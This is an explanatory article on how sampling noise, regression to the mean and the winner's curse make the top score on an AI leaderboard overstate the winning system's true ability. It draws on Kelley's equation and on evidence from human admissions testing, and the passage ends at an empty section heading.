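# Kelley's Paradox and the Winner's Curse in Choosing the Top-Scoring AI System

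## Background: test scores, noise and AI leaderboards

An AI leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI systems by their scores on the same test questions. Organisations use these rankings to choose which system to adopt, and researchers use them to claim progress, as Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues point out in *SOTA or Luck?* (2026). Each score is an average over a limited number of questions, so it reflects some luck as well as ability, and the system at the top has usually had good luck. Educational testers had the same problem with pupils' marks, and in the 1920s one of them, the American psychologist Truman Kelley, published an equation for estimating a pupil's real level from a single mark. The equation also applies to AI systems, with some complications.

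The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a leaderboard of AI models called the Intelligence Index. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first with 65 points, according to the firm's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), also from Artificial Analysis, puts GPT-6.2 Astra 5 points above its predecessor's 57, which is about 3 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 59. The announcement gave no confidence interval for any of these scores.

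Claude Fable 5.2 cost an average of $26.54 per task to run on the index, the most of the 73 models that Artificial Analysis compared on cost. Before paying for this top-scoring system, a buyer would want to know whether it would still lead by 3 points, and whether it would still score 65, on new questions of the same kind.

### What a leaderboard ranks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or problems, called tasks, with a rule for scoring each one. Some tasks require a short factual answer. Others require changing a software project or producing a set of finished business documents, which can take a system hundreds of steps.

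The Intelligence Index combines nine benchmarks. In Artificial Analysis's published methodology, the largest has 3,000 factual questions and the smallest has 40 physics problems. Six benchmarks with fewer than 150 tasks each make up 70% of the index but contain only 499 of its 5,156 tasks.

Each entry on a leaderboard is a system, which is an AI model and any scaffold it runs in. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and repeated attempts. For example, Artificial Analysis runs every model in its office projects benchmark with a scaffold called Stirrup, which lets the model execute code and take up to 500 turns per task.

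A model's score also depends on its settings. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported scores from 58 to 66 for Claude Fable 5.1 at five levels of effort (how much work the model puts into a task before finishing). That range is wider than the gap between first and fourth place in November. Raschka (2026), in *AA Intelligence Index*, warns that readers cannot tell from a difference in score what caused it, since training data, tool use, reasoning settings and computing power at the time of the test can all contribute.

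The score also depends on the version of the index. GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting scored 53 points when Artificial Analysis reported on it in September 2026. It scored 57 in late October, after Artificial Analysis added two benchmarks, upgraded three and removed three others. A buyer can compare scores within one version, but a rise from one version to the next may come entirely from the change in benchmarks.

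### True score and sampling error

Educational testers split every score into two parts:

observed score = true score + error

The observed score is the average a system got on the tasks it was given. The true score is the average it would get over all tasks of the kind the benchmark samples. The error is the difference between the two, and it averages to zero over many repetitions of the test. Xu and colleagues apply these definitions to leaderboards by treating a benchmark's tasks as independent random draws from a much larger population of possible tasks. Nobody can observe a true score directly, because that would require writing and running every task in the population.

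A true score does not measure performance on tasks of a different kind. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on work tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Even a buyer who knew every true score would have to ask how closely the benchmark resembles the work they need done.

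Sampling error is the part of an observed score that comes from which tasks happened to be drawn. On a benchmark where each task ends in a pass or a fail, its typical size follows from the true score p and the number of tasks N:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/N)

Each task is scored 1 or 0, and a score that equals 1 with probability p has variance p(1 − p). Averaging over N independent tasks divides this variance by N, and taking the square root gives the standard deviation of the average, in the same units as the score.

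SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 software engineering tasks. Two systems tied for first place at 79.2% in the snapshot that Xu and colleagues studied. For a system with a true score of 79%, the formula gives a standard error of √(0.79 × 0.21/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. Such a system would score within 1.8 points of 79% roughly two times in three, and below 75.4% or above 82.6% about one time in twenty. Because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of N, halving it takes four times as many tasks, or 2,000.

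The same formula gives a rough estimate of the noise in the Intelligence Index. One of the index's science benchmarks has 70 tasks and a weight of 15%. A system that passes half the tasks has a standard error of 6 percentage points on that benchmark, which adds 0.9 points of noise to the index. The formula does not fit the office-project benchmark, which Artificial Analysis scores partly through head-to-head comparisons. For the other eight benchmarks combined, it gives a standard error of at most about 1.5 index points, if the tasks are independent.

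A lead of 3 points is twice that, but the runner-up's score also has an error, which makes the gap noisier than either score. But both systems attempted the same tasks, and a selection of tasks that happens to suit one will often suit the other. This shared error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The amount that cancels cannot be calculated from the index scores alone, so they are not enough to determine whether the 3-point lead would hold on a new set of tasks.

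Published intervals help only if the reader knows which kind of noise they cover. A commenter in the forum thread *This is really a great achievement* quotes Artificial Analysis as estimating a 95% confidence interval of less than ±1% for an earlier version of the index, based on more than ten repeat runs of certain models. Repeat runs measure how much a score varies when a model attempts the same tasks again, but not how much it would vary with different tasks. Such an interval is therefore probably too narrow for a buyer whose own tasks will be new.

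Error bars also follow different conventions for width. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The bars on its main chart extend one standard error on either side of the mean, so they are about half as wide as a 95% interval.

Some of Artificial Analysis's other leaderboards do include intervals. They use Elo ratings, which are calculated from head-to-head comparisons between systems, as in chess. On a benchmark of professional work, Artificial Analysis rated Claude Fable 5.1 at 1,853 and Claude Opus 5 at 1,824, with overlapping intervals. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) reports that on a benchmark of 55 tasks in building 3D scenes, Claude Fable 5.2 had 1,271 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had 1,204. Their 95% intervals, 1,246 to 1,297 and 1,176 to 1,232, did not overlap. Luck could easily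 explain the lead on professional work, although overlapping intervals do not prove that two systems are equal. Luck is a much less likely explanation for the lead on 3D scenes.

### Reliability

An error of 1.8 percentage points hardly matters among systems whose true scores lie 30 points apart. Among systems that lie one point apart it can decide the order. Testers express this with a ratio called reliability, written ρ:

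ρ = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

If errors are unrelated to true scores, the variance of observed scores is the variance of true scores plus the variance of the errors. Reliability is then the share of the observed variance that comes from differences in true scores, and it lies between 0 and 1.

Reliability depends on the group as well as on the test. The standard error of 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified corresponds to an error variance of about 3.3. If the true scores in a mixed field of old and new systems have a standard deviation of 10 points, their variance is 100. Reliability is then 100/103.3, or 0.97, and the ranking is mostly sound. If a buyer looks only at strong systems whose true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the variance of true scores is 4 and reliability falls to 4/7.3, or 0.55, even though the tasks and scoring are the same. Buyers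 tend to choose among the strongest systems, so almost half of the variation in the scores they compare could be noise, even on a benchmark that separates the whole field very well.

### Regression to the mean and Kelley's equation

Regression to the mean is the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by less extreme ones when measurement is imperfect. Suppose a group of systems takes a benchmark and then a second one made of fresh tasks of the same kind. The systems with the highest scores on the first benchmark got them through both skill and luck. Their skill carries over to the second benchmark, but their luck does not, because their errors on the new tasks average zero. As a group they score lower the second time, and the systems that came last score higher.

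This can happen without any change in the systems. The pattern also appears in reverse, since the systems that lead on the second benchmark will, on average, have scored lower on the first. A real decline over time could not produce that. A customer who sees a leading system's score drop on a re-test may suspect that the developer quietly made it worse, even though some drop was to be expected.

Kelley's equation gives the expected size of the fall:

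estimated true score = ρ × observed score + (1 − ρ) × group mean

Kelley's formula is the straight line that best predicts true scores from observed scores within one group. Its slope is the covariance of the two scores divided by the variance of the observed scores. Because errors are uncorrelated with true scores, that covariance equals the variance of the true scores, so the slope is the ratio of true-score variance to observed-score variance, which is the reliability ρ. The line passes through the group mean because errors average zero across the group.

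If ρ is 1, the test has no noise and the best estimate is the observed score. If ρ is 0, all the differences between systems are noise, and the best estimate for every system is the group mean. Real tests fall in between. For an observed score of 75, a group mean of 55 and a reliability of 0.8, the equation gives 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 55 = 71. By this estimate, 16 of the system's 20 points above the mean are due to ability and 4 to luck.

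The estimate of 71 is the average true score of all the systems that might have scored 75, so any one system's true score may be higher or lower. If observed scores in the group have a standard deviation of 10 points, the true scores behind an observed 75 have a standard deviation of about 4. A true score of 75 is still quite possible, but 67 is about as likely. The estimate also depends on the choice of group. If the group mean were 65, the same observed 75 would give an estimate of 73. This dependence causes Kelley's paradox, in which equal scores from different groups lead to different estimates of ability.

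### The winner's curse

The winner's curse is the expected amount by which the top observed score exceeds the winner's true score. It arises because choosing the highest of many noisy scores favours systems whose errors happened to be positive.

The name "winner's curse" comes from auctions for oil leases. Each company estimates how much oil lies under a tract and bids accordingly, so the company with the most optimistic estimate tends to win and then find less oil than it paid for. Xu and colleagues cite a 1971 paper by Capen and colleagues for the idea, and note that researchers have since found the same effect in genetics and clinical trials.

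Xu and colleagues show that even when each score is correct on average, sorting the scores is enough to make the top one too high. A buyer who had settled on Claude Fable 5.2 before seeing any results could take its 65 as a fair estimate of its true score on the index, but one who picks it because it came first among 74 models should expect the true score to be somewhat lower. How much lower depends on the noise and on how many close rivals it had.

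## Kelley's paradox in human testing

The statistician Howard Wainer named Kelley's paradox, in which equal scores from different groups lead to different estimates of ability. It holds for any groups, including groups of AI systems, but most of the evidence comes from university and medical school admissions.

### One score, two estimates

Suppose that two pupils both score 75 on a test. One belongs to a group with a mean of 55 and the other to a group with a mean of 70, and the test has a reliability of 0.8 within each group. Kelley's equation gives:

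lower-scoring group: 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 55 = 71

higher-scoring group: 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 70 = 74

The pupil from the lower-scoring group loses 4 points, while the other, who is only 5 points above the group's mean, loses 1. The gap between the estimates is:

(1 − ρ) × difference between the group means = 0.2 × 15 = 3 points

The observed score does not appear in this formula, so the gap is 3 points at every score. The gap is zero if the test has no noise or the groups have the same mean.

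Eriksson and Häggström (2014), in *Lord's Paradox in a Continuous Setting and a Regression Artifact*, explain the gap in terms of luck. When two children of different ability get the same score, the abler one must have had worse luck. High ability is more common in the higher-scoring group, so the abler child usually comes from that group. The child from the higher-scoring group will therefore tend to do better on a second test, even if neither has learned anything in between.

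Both estimates are below 75 because both pupils scored above their group's mean. The raw score's group-level bias is relative, and it appears when a selector treats everyone with the same score alike. Suppose the groups are the same size and observed scores in each are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. About 87% of the pupils who score 75 then come from the higher-scoring group, and the average true score of everyone at 75 is 73.6. A selector who uses 73.6 for all of them overstates the true scores of pupils from the lower-scoring group by 2.6 points on average and understates those of the others by 0.4.

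### Fair tests and unequal errors

The test in this example treats everyone alike. A pupil with a true score of 72 would average 72 over many versions of it, whichever group the pupil came from. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts, in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* (2008), call this property measurement invariance: people of equal ability have the same chance of getting any given score, regardless of their group. A test without it is directly unfair. For example, a mathematics test that uses a story about sailing might give lower scores to pupils who have never seen a boat than to equally able pupils who have.

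Measurement invariance means that people of equal ability have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to. A selector has to infer ability from scores, and that inference also depends on how common each level of ability is in the group.

An older definition of an unbiased test, which Anne Cleary proposed in 1968, takes the selector's perspective and requires that equal scores predict equal later performance in every group. Borsboom and colleagues cite a proof by Roger Millsap that, except in some unusual cases, a test cannot meet both definitions if the groups differ in ability. For instance, the test in the example above would satisfy Cleary's definition if it deducted 3.75 points from every member of the lower-scoring group, because an observed 75 would then correspond to an expected true score of 74 in both groups. But the deduction would penalise people for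 their group, which is one reason Borsboom and colleagues prefer measurement invariance as the definition.

Even a fair test makes more mistakes about some groups than others once a selector sets a pass mark. In one of their examples, every candidate deserves to pass. In the lower-scoring group, 80% of candidates are one unit above the required ability and 20% are two units above. These proportions are reversed in the higher-scoring group. In both groups, a candidate one unit above the required ability has a 16% chance of failing through bad luck, and a candidate two units above has a 2% chance. As a result, 13% of the lower-scoring group wrongly fail, compared with 5% of the higher-scoring group.

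Borsboom and colleagues also simulated selecting the top 5% and the top 25% of candidates from two equally large groups whose mean abilities were one standard deviation apart. The proportion of deserving candidates who got in was 5 to 10 percentage points lower in the lower-scoring group. The proportion of successful candidates who deserved their place was also lower in that group, by up to 20 points on the less reliable tests. Noise therefore made able members of the lower-scoring group miss out more often and made a pass weaker evidence of their ability. The direction of both differences depends on ability varying equally widely in the two groups.

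The reliability that matters for an admissions test is its reliability among applicants. Borsboom and colleagues put the reliability of the SAT, the main American college entrance test, at over 0.80 and often over 0.90 in the general population. It may be considerably lower among applicants to any one university, because students tend to apply where their scores fit.

### American students with equal admission scores

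In *Three Statistical Paradoxes in the Interpretation of Group Differences* (2006), Wainer and Brown looked for Kelley's paradox in medical education. They matched students' scores on the biological sciences part of the Medical College Admission Test (MCAT) with their later scores on Step 1 of the United States medical licensing examination, then compared Black and white students, whose average scores differed. Kelley's equation predicted that white students would score about ten points higher on Step 1 than Black students with the same MCAT scores, and white students did score higher.

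The equation takes the group means as given and does not account for why they differ. Unequal schools, family income and access to preparation could all contribute, but the prediction would be the same for any mixture of causes. It would also be the same for any other two groups with those means.

The licensing examination, however, is a different test from the admission test. Students take it after a period of medical training, and anything that affected the groups differently during that time would also contribute to the gap. Borsboom and colleagues mention stereotype threat, in which the fear of confirming a negative belief about one's group lowers performance. If the groups differ in the ability that the admission test measures, and the test is noisy, then regression to the mean must account for some of the gap, but the fact that the gap is in the predicted direction does not show how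 much.

Other American studies have mostly found similar results. Borsboom and colleagues describe overprediction as the typical result, meaning that students from lower-scoring minority groups get somewhat lower grades than their test scores predict. *A measurement perspective on affirmative action in U.S. medical education* (2013) reports a consensus among measurement experts that college admission tests, including the MCAT, show no significant bias in prediction, where bias means predictions that are consistently too low for a group.

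In *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*, Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025) analysed the first-year grades of 14,620 students at several of the most selective American colleges, adjusting for high-school grades and other details of the application. Among students with an SAT score of 1400, those from less advantaged high schools had averages 0.03 lower on a four-point scale, which could be chance. The gap was 0.04 for students from low-income families, 0.07 for first-generation college students and 0.11 for students from underrepresented racial and ethnic groups. An extra 100 SAT points predicted an average about 0.1 higher, so even the largest gap was equivalent to only about 100 points.

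These gaps are in the direction that Kelley's equation predicts, but they come only from students whom the colleges admitted. Friedman and colleagues note that a student admitted with a low score probably had other strengths. If colleges weighed those strengths differently for different groups, comparing students with equal scores would mix the effect of that difference with any effect of noise.

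### The Strivers dispute

In 1999 Anthony Carnevale of the Educational Testing Service, which administered the SAT, proposed that colleges identify "Strivers," students who scored at least 200 points above what was typical for their background. He argued that a Striver who scored 1000 despite poorer schools and fewer resources was really performing at the level of a 1200, so the raw score understated the student's ability.

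Wainer used Kelley's equation to argue the opposite. A score far above the average for a student's background is likely to include more good luck than the same score from a student whose background average is close to it. The best estimate of the Striver's true score is therefore below 1000, and below the estimate for a student from a richer background with the same score.

The statistician Alan Zaslavsky replied that the choice of group to regress towards is an empirical question, and gave the example of runners who wear weights. Suppose a coach is choosing a team, and a runner wearing weights finishes in the same time as one without. If they raced again under the same conditions, Kelley's equation would predict a faster time for the runner without weights, because weighted runners are slower on average and their fast times owe more to luck. But if everyone runs without weights after joining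 the team, the runner who wore them before may well be faster, and the average time of weighted runners is the wrong value to regress towards.

In the earlier example, Kelley's equation puts the pupil from the lower-scoring group 3 points behind. Suppose that members of this group have a handicap that lowers their test scores by h points and disappears once they are admitted. The pupil's expected later performance is then 71 + h, compared with 74 for the pupil from the other group. The first pupil is expected to do better if h is more than 3, which is only a fifth of the 15-point difference between the group means. In general, Carnevale's conclusion holds if more than a fraction 1 − ρ of that difference is temporary, so less of it has to be temporary when the test is more reliable.

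At British medical schools, students from lower-scoring secondary schools did better than students with the same entry grades from higher-scoring ones. Kelley's equation predicts that they would do worse, if each secondary school is treated as a group. *What is the effect of secondary (high) schooling on subsequent medical school performance?* (Mwandigha, Tiffin and colleagues, 2018) studied 2,107 students who entered 18 medical schools in 2008, comparing those with the same grades in their A-levels, the examinations at the end of secondary school in England. Students with AAB or ABB from the weakest secondary schools performed about as well as students with AAA from the strongest ones, and Mwandigha and colleagues suggested lowering the entry requirement for applicants from the weakest schools by one to two grades.

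The advantage was largest in examinations of knowledge, and it shrank as the course went on. The advantage would make sense if A-level grades partly reflect the quality of a school's teaching, which stops helping pupils once they leave. The reason it faded is less clear, but Mwandigha and colleagues suggest that university may even out earlier differences, and that later examinations depend more on practical skills.

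*The UKCAT-12 study* (McManus et al., 2013) found the same pattern in first-year results at 12 British medical schools. Students from selective schools did less well, and the main reason was their schools' average A-level results rather than selection itself. In Portugal, *Do students from public schools fare better in medical school* reports that students from public schools outperformed those from private schools, at least in the early years. The difference remained whether or not a student's school had inflated its pupils' grades, which had been one possible explanation for the private-school students' weaker results.

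Admission could also have contributed to these results, because a student from a weak school who gets into medical school may have impressed the selectors in ways that grades do not record. Even so, the British and Portuguese findings are evidence against any general rule that high scores from disadvantaged students overstate their later performance, and the American findings are equally evidence against a rule that they understate it. The American studies also used different exams and definitions of disadvantage from the British and Portuguese ones. A-levels test what a school has taught over two years, so the school may affect A-level results more than SAT scores, although none of these studies compared the two directly.

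### Separating noise from real change

Eriksson and Häggström show that noise can easily be mistaken for a real difference between groups. They simulated 105 children who took a test twice with no change in ability. The children varied in a trait that was related to ability, and half of the variance in test scores among children with the same level of the trait was noise. In more than 98% of 1,000 simulations, a standard regression that compared children with equal first scores found that the trait predicted improvement. The apparent effect averaged 0.2, which is the true relation between trait and ability, 0.4, multiplied by the share of noise, 0.5. The gap in Kelley's paradox likewise equals the difference in means multiplied by 1 − ρ.

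They also show that equivalent data could arise if the tests were perfect and the trait really did affect learning. Two rounds of scores are therefore not enough to tell which explanation is correct. The same is true of an admission score and a licensing score.

Eriksson and Häggström take up Gerard van Breukelen's suggestion to give the test twice before any teaching begins, which can help to resolve the problem. If children with equal scores on the first test already differ by group on the second, the difference comes from noise. Researchers can then subtract it from the difference that appears after the teaching.

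Later results are also weaker evidence of a test's fairness than they seem. Wicherts and Millsap (2009) state the problem in the title of a short article, *The absence of underprediction does not imply the absence of measurement bias*. Suppose that the test in the earlier example unfairly took 2 points from every member of the lower-scoring group. A pupil from that group with an observed 75 would have scored 77 on a fair test, and the estimate would be 0.8 × 77 + 0.2 × 55 = 72.6. This is still below the 74 for the other group. A researcher would find that the test overpredicted the group's performance, and might conclude that it did the group no harm. For the same reason, Friedman and colleagues' results are good evidence that the SAT does not underpredict disadvantaged students' grades at these colleges, but they do not establish that it measures every group in the same way.

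### Statistical discrimination

Economists use the same equation to explain how an employer without prejudice might still treat groups differently. Edmund Phelps, in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (1972), considered an employer who can see an applicant's test score and group but not how productive the applicant will be. Kelley's equation, with productivity in place of the true score, gives the most accurate prediction. If two applicants have the same score, an employer who relies on this prediction will offer less to the one from the group with the lower mean. *Regression To The Mean Fallacies*, an online guide, adds that people who work with uncorrected scores may learn to make this adjustment from experience.

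Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain's *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (1977) examines what happens when a test is less reliable for one group. Suppose both groups have a mean of 60, but the test has a reliability of 0.8 in one and 0.5 in the other. An observed score of 80 gives an estimate of 76 in the first group and 70 in the second. At an observed 40, the estimates are 44 and 50. The less reliable test hurts its group's best candidates and helps its weakest, but each group's average pay still matches its average productivity. Friedman and colleagues' figures show a similar pattern at high scores, where first-generation students' shortfall in grades grew from 0.035 at an SAT score of 1300 to 0.10 at 1500. A less reliable test would produce that widening, but so would other causes.

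Accuracy on average does not make it fair to judge a person by a group. Consider two applicants who both have a true score of 75, one from the group with a mean of 55 and the other from the group with a mean of 70. Over many tests, both applicants' raw scores would average 75, but their Kelley estimates would average 71 and 74. The adjustment reduces the employer's errors overall, but it marks down an able applicant because of other people's results, which the applicant cannot change. Everyone also belongs to many groups, such as a school, a region and an age group, and each would give a different estimate.

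Wainer, whom Borsboom and colleagues quote, separates two uses of a test. A doctor making a diagnosis or a teacher planning a course of study wants the most accurate measurement, and should use information about groups. A selection test is a contest, and it would be wrong to prefer one of two candidates with equal scores because of their mothers' education. Borsboom and colleagues tend to agree, but they point out that if selection ignores groups and more of the accepted candidates from one group then struggle, other people may take this as a reason for prejudice.

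A more reliable test reduces the conflict between accuracy and equal treatment, because the gap between the estimates shrinks as the noise decreases. In the example with means of 55 and 70, a test four times as long would raise the reliability from 0.8 to about 0.94 and cut the gap from 3 points to 0.9. Borsboom and colleagues doubt that this is often practical, since test makers already have limited time and money.

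## Theory: how far the top score overstates the winner

The size of the winner's curse depends on how noisy the scores are, how much of that noise the systems share, how many close contenders there are, and how far apart their true scores are.

### Why picking the highest score adds bias

Suppose that two systems both have a true score of 79%, and that a benchmark gives each of them either 77% or 81% with equal probability. Each system's score averages 79%, so neither score is biased. If the errors are independent, both systems score 77% a quarter of the time. The rest of the time the top score is 81%, so the top score averages 80%. A buyer who picks the top scorer and trusts its score will overestimate the system's true score by one percentage point on average.

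The top score can overstate the winner even when the systems are not equally good. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) proved that when a decision maker picks the option with the highest estimated value, that option will on average be worth less than its estimate, or at best the same, even if each estimate is correct on average. They called the shortfall disappointment, and it corresponds to the winner's curse on a leaderboard.

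Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) give a short proof. Call the system with the highest observed score the winner, and the system with the highest true score the best system. The winner's observed score is at least as high as the best system's, or it would not have won. The winner's true score is no higher than the best system's, by definition. Together these give:

winner's observed score − winner's true score ≥ best system's observed score − best system's true score

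The right-hand side averages zero, because the best system is the same one on every set of tasks and its score is unbiased. The left-hand side must therefore average at least zero, and it averages exactly zero only if the best system always wins. The proof does not require the errors to be normally distributed, independent or equally large.

The top scorer can still be a good choice even if its score is biased. *The optimizer's curse*, a 2026 post on Columbia University's statistical modelling blog, explains that the problem is over-optimism about the value of the choice. The post also considers a series of separate decisions, each between two options. A company that picks a system for each of its departments faces the same situation. If it adds up the winning scores to forecast the total benefit, the errors will not cancel out, because every choice favoured a score raised by luck.

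### Equal systems

If several systems have the same true score, the winner's curse is, on average, the largest of their errors. A score averaged over hundreds of tasks has a roughly normal error, so we can calculate the curse in standard errors.

Let F(x) be the probability that one system's error is below x. If the errors of k systems are independent, the probability that all of them are below x is F(x)^k. A single system has a 16% chance of scoring more than one standard error above its true score. Among ten equal systems, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.84^10, or about 82%.

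The average largest error has no simple formula, but the online guide *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists exact values. The last column of this table converts these values to percentage points for systems with a true score of 79% on 500 tasks, where the standard error is 1.82 points.

| Number of equal systems | Expected excess of the top score, in standard errors | Expected excess, in percentage points |
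|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.6 |

With ten systems, the top score would average 79 + 1.54 × 1.82, or about 81.8%, even though none of them is better than 79%. Each additional system increases the excess by less. The second adds 0.56 standard errors and the hundredth adds less than 0.01, so a rough count of the close contenders is enough for an estimate.

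Luck also creates gaps between equal systems. The second-highest of ten errors averages 1.00 standard errors, so the runner-up would score about 80.8%, a point behind the winner. The lowest score would average 76.2%. A buyer who saw ten scores spread over more than 5 points, with the leader one point ahead, could easily believe the systems differed in ability. Xu and colleagues use the term "rank-induced bias" for the distortion at each place on a leaderboard. Among equal systems, it raises the scores near the top and lowers those near the bottom.

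When some scores are noisier than others, choosing the top score favours the systems with the noisiest scores. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes ten bidders for an item that is worth the same to all of them. If one bidder's estimate is perfect, that bidder wins only when the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. Similarly, a system scored on very many tasks would rarely finish above nine equally good systems scored on a few dozen.

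### Errors that systems share

These figures assume that luck affects each system's score independently. Systems that attempt the same tasks share some of their luck, and shared luck cannot change which of them scores higher.

Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two systems. It is a different quantity from the reliability ρ. For tasks that end in a pass or a fail, r is also the correlation between two systems' results on a single task, because averaging over N tasks divides the covariance and the variances by the same number. If every pair of systems has the same correlation, each system's error can be split into two parts:

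error = standard error × (√r × shared luck + √(1 − r) × own luck)

Shared luck and each system's own luck are independent normal variables with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The weights are correct because the expression in brackets has variance r + (1 − r) = 1, and shared luck, the only part two systems have in common, gives them a covariance of r. *Improving the Power of Bonferroni Adjustments* (2026) uses the same split in statistical testing.

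Shared luck adds the same amount to every score, so the system with the most luck of its own has the largest error. Shared luck averages zero over many benchmarks, which leaves:

expected excess = √(1 − r) × standard error × expected maximum for independent errors

At r = 0.75 the factor is √0.25, or one half. The excess for ten equal systems falls from 2.8 to 1.4 percentage points, and the winner's average lead over the runner-up from 1 point to 0.5. A weaker correlation of r = 0.25 removes only 13% of the excess. Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed more generally how to obtain results for equally correlated variables from those for independent ones. Using a single value of r is a simplification, because some pairs of real systems may be more alike than others. A later section gives measured correlations.

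By the earlier estimate, which leaves out the office-project benchmark, noise in the Intelligence Index is at most about 1.5 points. If the top four models had the same true score, the leader's score would be too high by up to about 1.5 points with independent errors, or up to about 0.8 points with errors correlated at r = 0.75.

A high correlation reduces the bias from selection, but not other errors in the top score. If the benchmark's tasks happened to be easy, every system would score lower on new ones. The tasks are as likely to be too hard as too easy, so this error does not contribute to the winner's curse, but it does affect a buyer who needs to know how well the chosen system will perform.

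### Unequal systems

Smith and Winkler also simulated three options whose true values were separated by equal gaps, using independent estimates with a standard error of 1. The published table of results was wrong. In February 2007 they issued a correction (Smith and Winkler 2007), which attributes the mistake to an error in the simulation model. Ben-Haim's notes, from twelve years later, still reproduce the original figures. This table gives the original and corrected figures for selected gaps.

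| Gap between neighbouring true values, in standard errors | Probability of choosing the best option | Expected disappointment as published in 2006 | Corrected expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2.0 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3.0 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The original figures imply that a gap of one standard error between neighbouring true scores removes about three quarters of the disappointment found among equal options, but it actually removes only about a third. If a benchmark has a standard error of 1.8 points and three systems have true scores of 77.2%, 79% and 80.8%, the top score will still be about 1 point too high on average.

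Both versions show that disappointment is greatest when the options are equal, even though a wrong choice then does the buyer the least harm. Luck decides the order of equal systems, so the winner is always the one with the most luck. A system that is far ahead will win with good, average or bad luck, so the errors in its score average out to almost nothing.

Disappointment can be divided into two parts:

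disappointment = (top estimate − true value of the best option) + (true value of the best option − true value of the chosen option)

The second part is the average loss from choosing wrongly. The figures published in 2006 closely match the first part alone, so the difference between the original and corrected figures is roughly this loss. It is zero when the options are equal, rises to about a third of a standard error at a gap of 0.8, and falls to 0.16 at a gap of 2. As the gap grows, each wrong choice loses more, but wrong choices become rarer.

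Xu and colleagues give an example in which two systems, with true scores of 50% and 50.5% and independent errors, attempt 500 tasks. Over 3,000 simulated benchmarks, the winning score averaged 51.51% while the winner's true score averaged 50.28%, an excess of 1.23 percentage points. The worse system won 43.4% of the time, but always choosing the better one would have raised the chosen system's true score by only 0.22 points on average. When the true scores were 10 points apart, the exact expected excess was less than 0.01 points.

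For two such systems, a buyer loses at most about 0.54 points on average by sometimes choosing the wrong one. This maximum occurs when their true scores are about 2.4 points apart, where the winner's curse is about 0.95 points. A buyer comparing two close systems therefore has more reason to distrust the winning score than to worry about having picked the wrong system. The score still matters if the buyer needs a minimum level of performance or is deciding whether to buy any system at all.

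A leaderboard usually has many systems at uneven distances from one another. If their true scores are normally distributed and their errors are independent, Kelley's equation gives the expected excess. The equation moves the top score towards the group mean by a fraction 1 − ρ of its distance from that mean. On average, this distance is the standard deviation of the observed scores multiplied by the expected maximum. Because errors make up a share 1 − ρ of the observed variance, the result simplifies to:

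expected excess = √(1 − ρ) × standard error × expected maximum

In the earlier examples for SWE-bench Verified, reliability was 0.55 among strong systems and 0.97 in a mixed field. With ten systems, the top score is expected to overstate the winner's true score by about 1.9 percentage points in the strong group and 0.5 in the mixed one, compared with 2.8 if all ten had equal true scores. These figures are only rough guides because the true scores of the best AI systems may not follow a normal distribution, especially if many developers reach about the same level at the same time.

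### The number of tasks

A larger benchmark reduces the winner's curse by reducing the noise. Xu and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the expected excess of the top score on a benchmark with N tasks is approximately:

expected excess ≈ δ/√N

The constant δ depends on the number of systems tied for the highest true score and on how their results vary and correlate on individual tasks. For ten systems with equal true scores and independent errors, δ is 1.54 × √(p(1 − p)). As with the standard error, halving the excess takes about four times as many tasks.

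Rearranging the formula gives the number of tasks needed to bring the expected excess down to a chosen level ε:

N ≈ (δ/ε)²

Xu and colleagues applied this rule to SWE-bench Verified. They calculated that δ was about 25.1 percentage points from their estimate of the excess in the top score on its 500 tasks. Reducing the expected excess to 1 point would require 631 tasks, 0.5 points would require 2,522, and 0.1 points would require 63,035. It would be hard to build a benchmark with 63,035 tasks of this kind, because someone has to prepare and check each software problem.

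The proof assumes that systems fall into tiers, with the same true score within each tier and fixed gaps between tiers. Xu and colleagues call this "a deliberate modeling idealization", since two real systems are unlikely to have identical true scores. They use exact ties to represent systems whose true scores are too close for the available tasks to separate.

This leaves out small but real differences within a tier. As a benchmark grows, its noise eventually becomes smaller than these differences. The better system then starts to win regularly, and the excess falls faster than the formula predicts. For example, if two systems have true scores of 50% and 52% and independent errors, the expected excess is about 1.03 points on 500 tasks. On 2,000 tasks it is about 0.28 points, rather than the 0.52 that the rule would give. For systems like these, the rule overestimates the number of tasks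 needed.

The rule also assumes that the systems and the type of task stay the same. New competitors may cancel some of the benefit of new tasks. If the number of equal leaders rose from ten to a hundred, the expected maximum would rise from 1.54 to 2.51, and the benchmark would need about 2.7 times as many tasks to keep the expected excess constant. A larger benchmark also would not correct for contamination, where a system has already seen tasks or answers in training.

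### State-of-the-art claims

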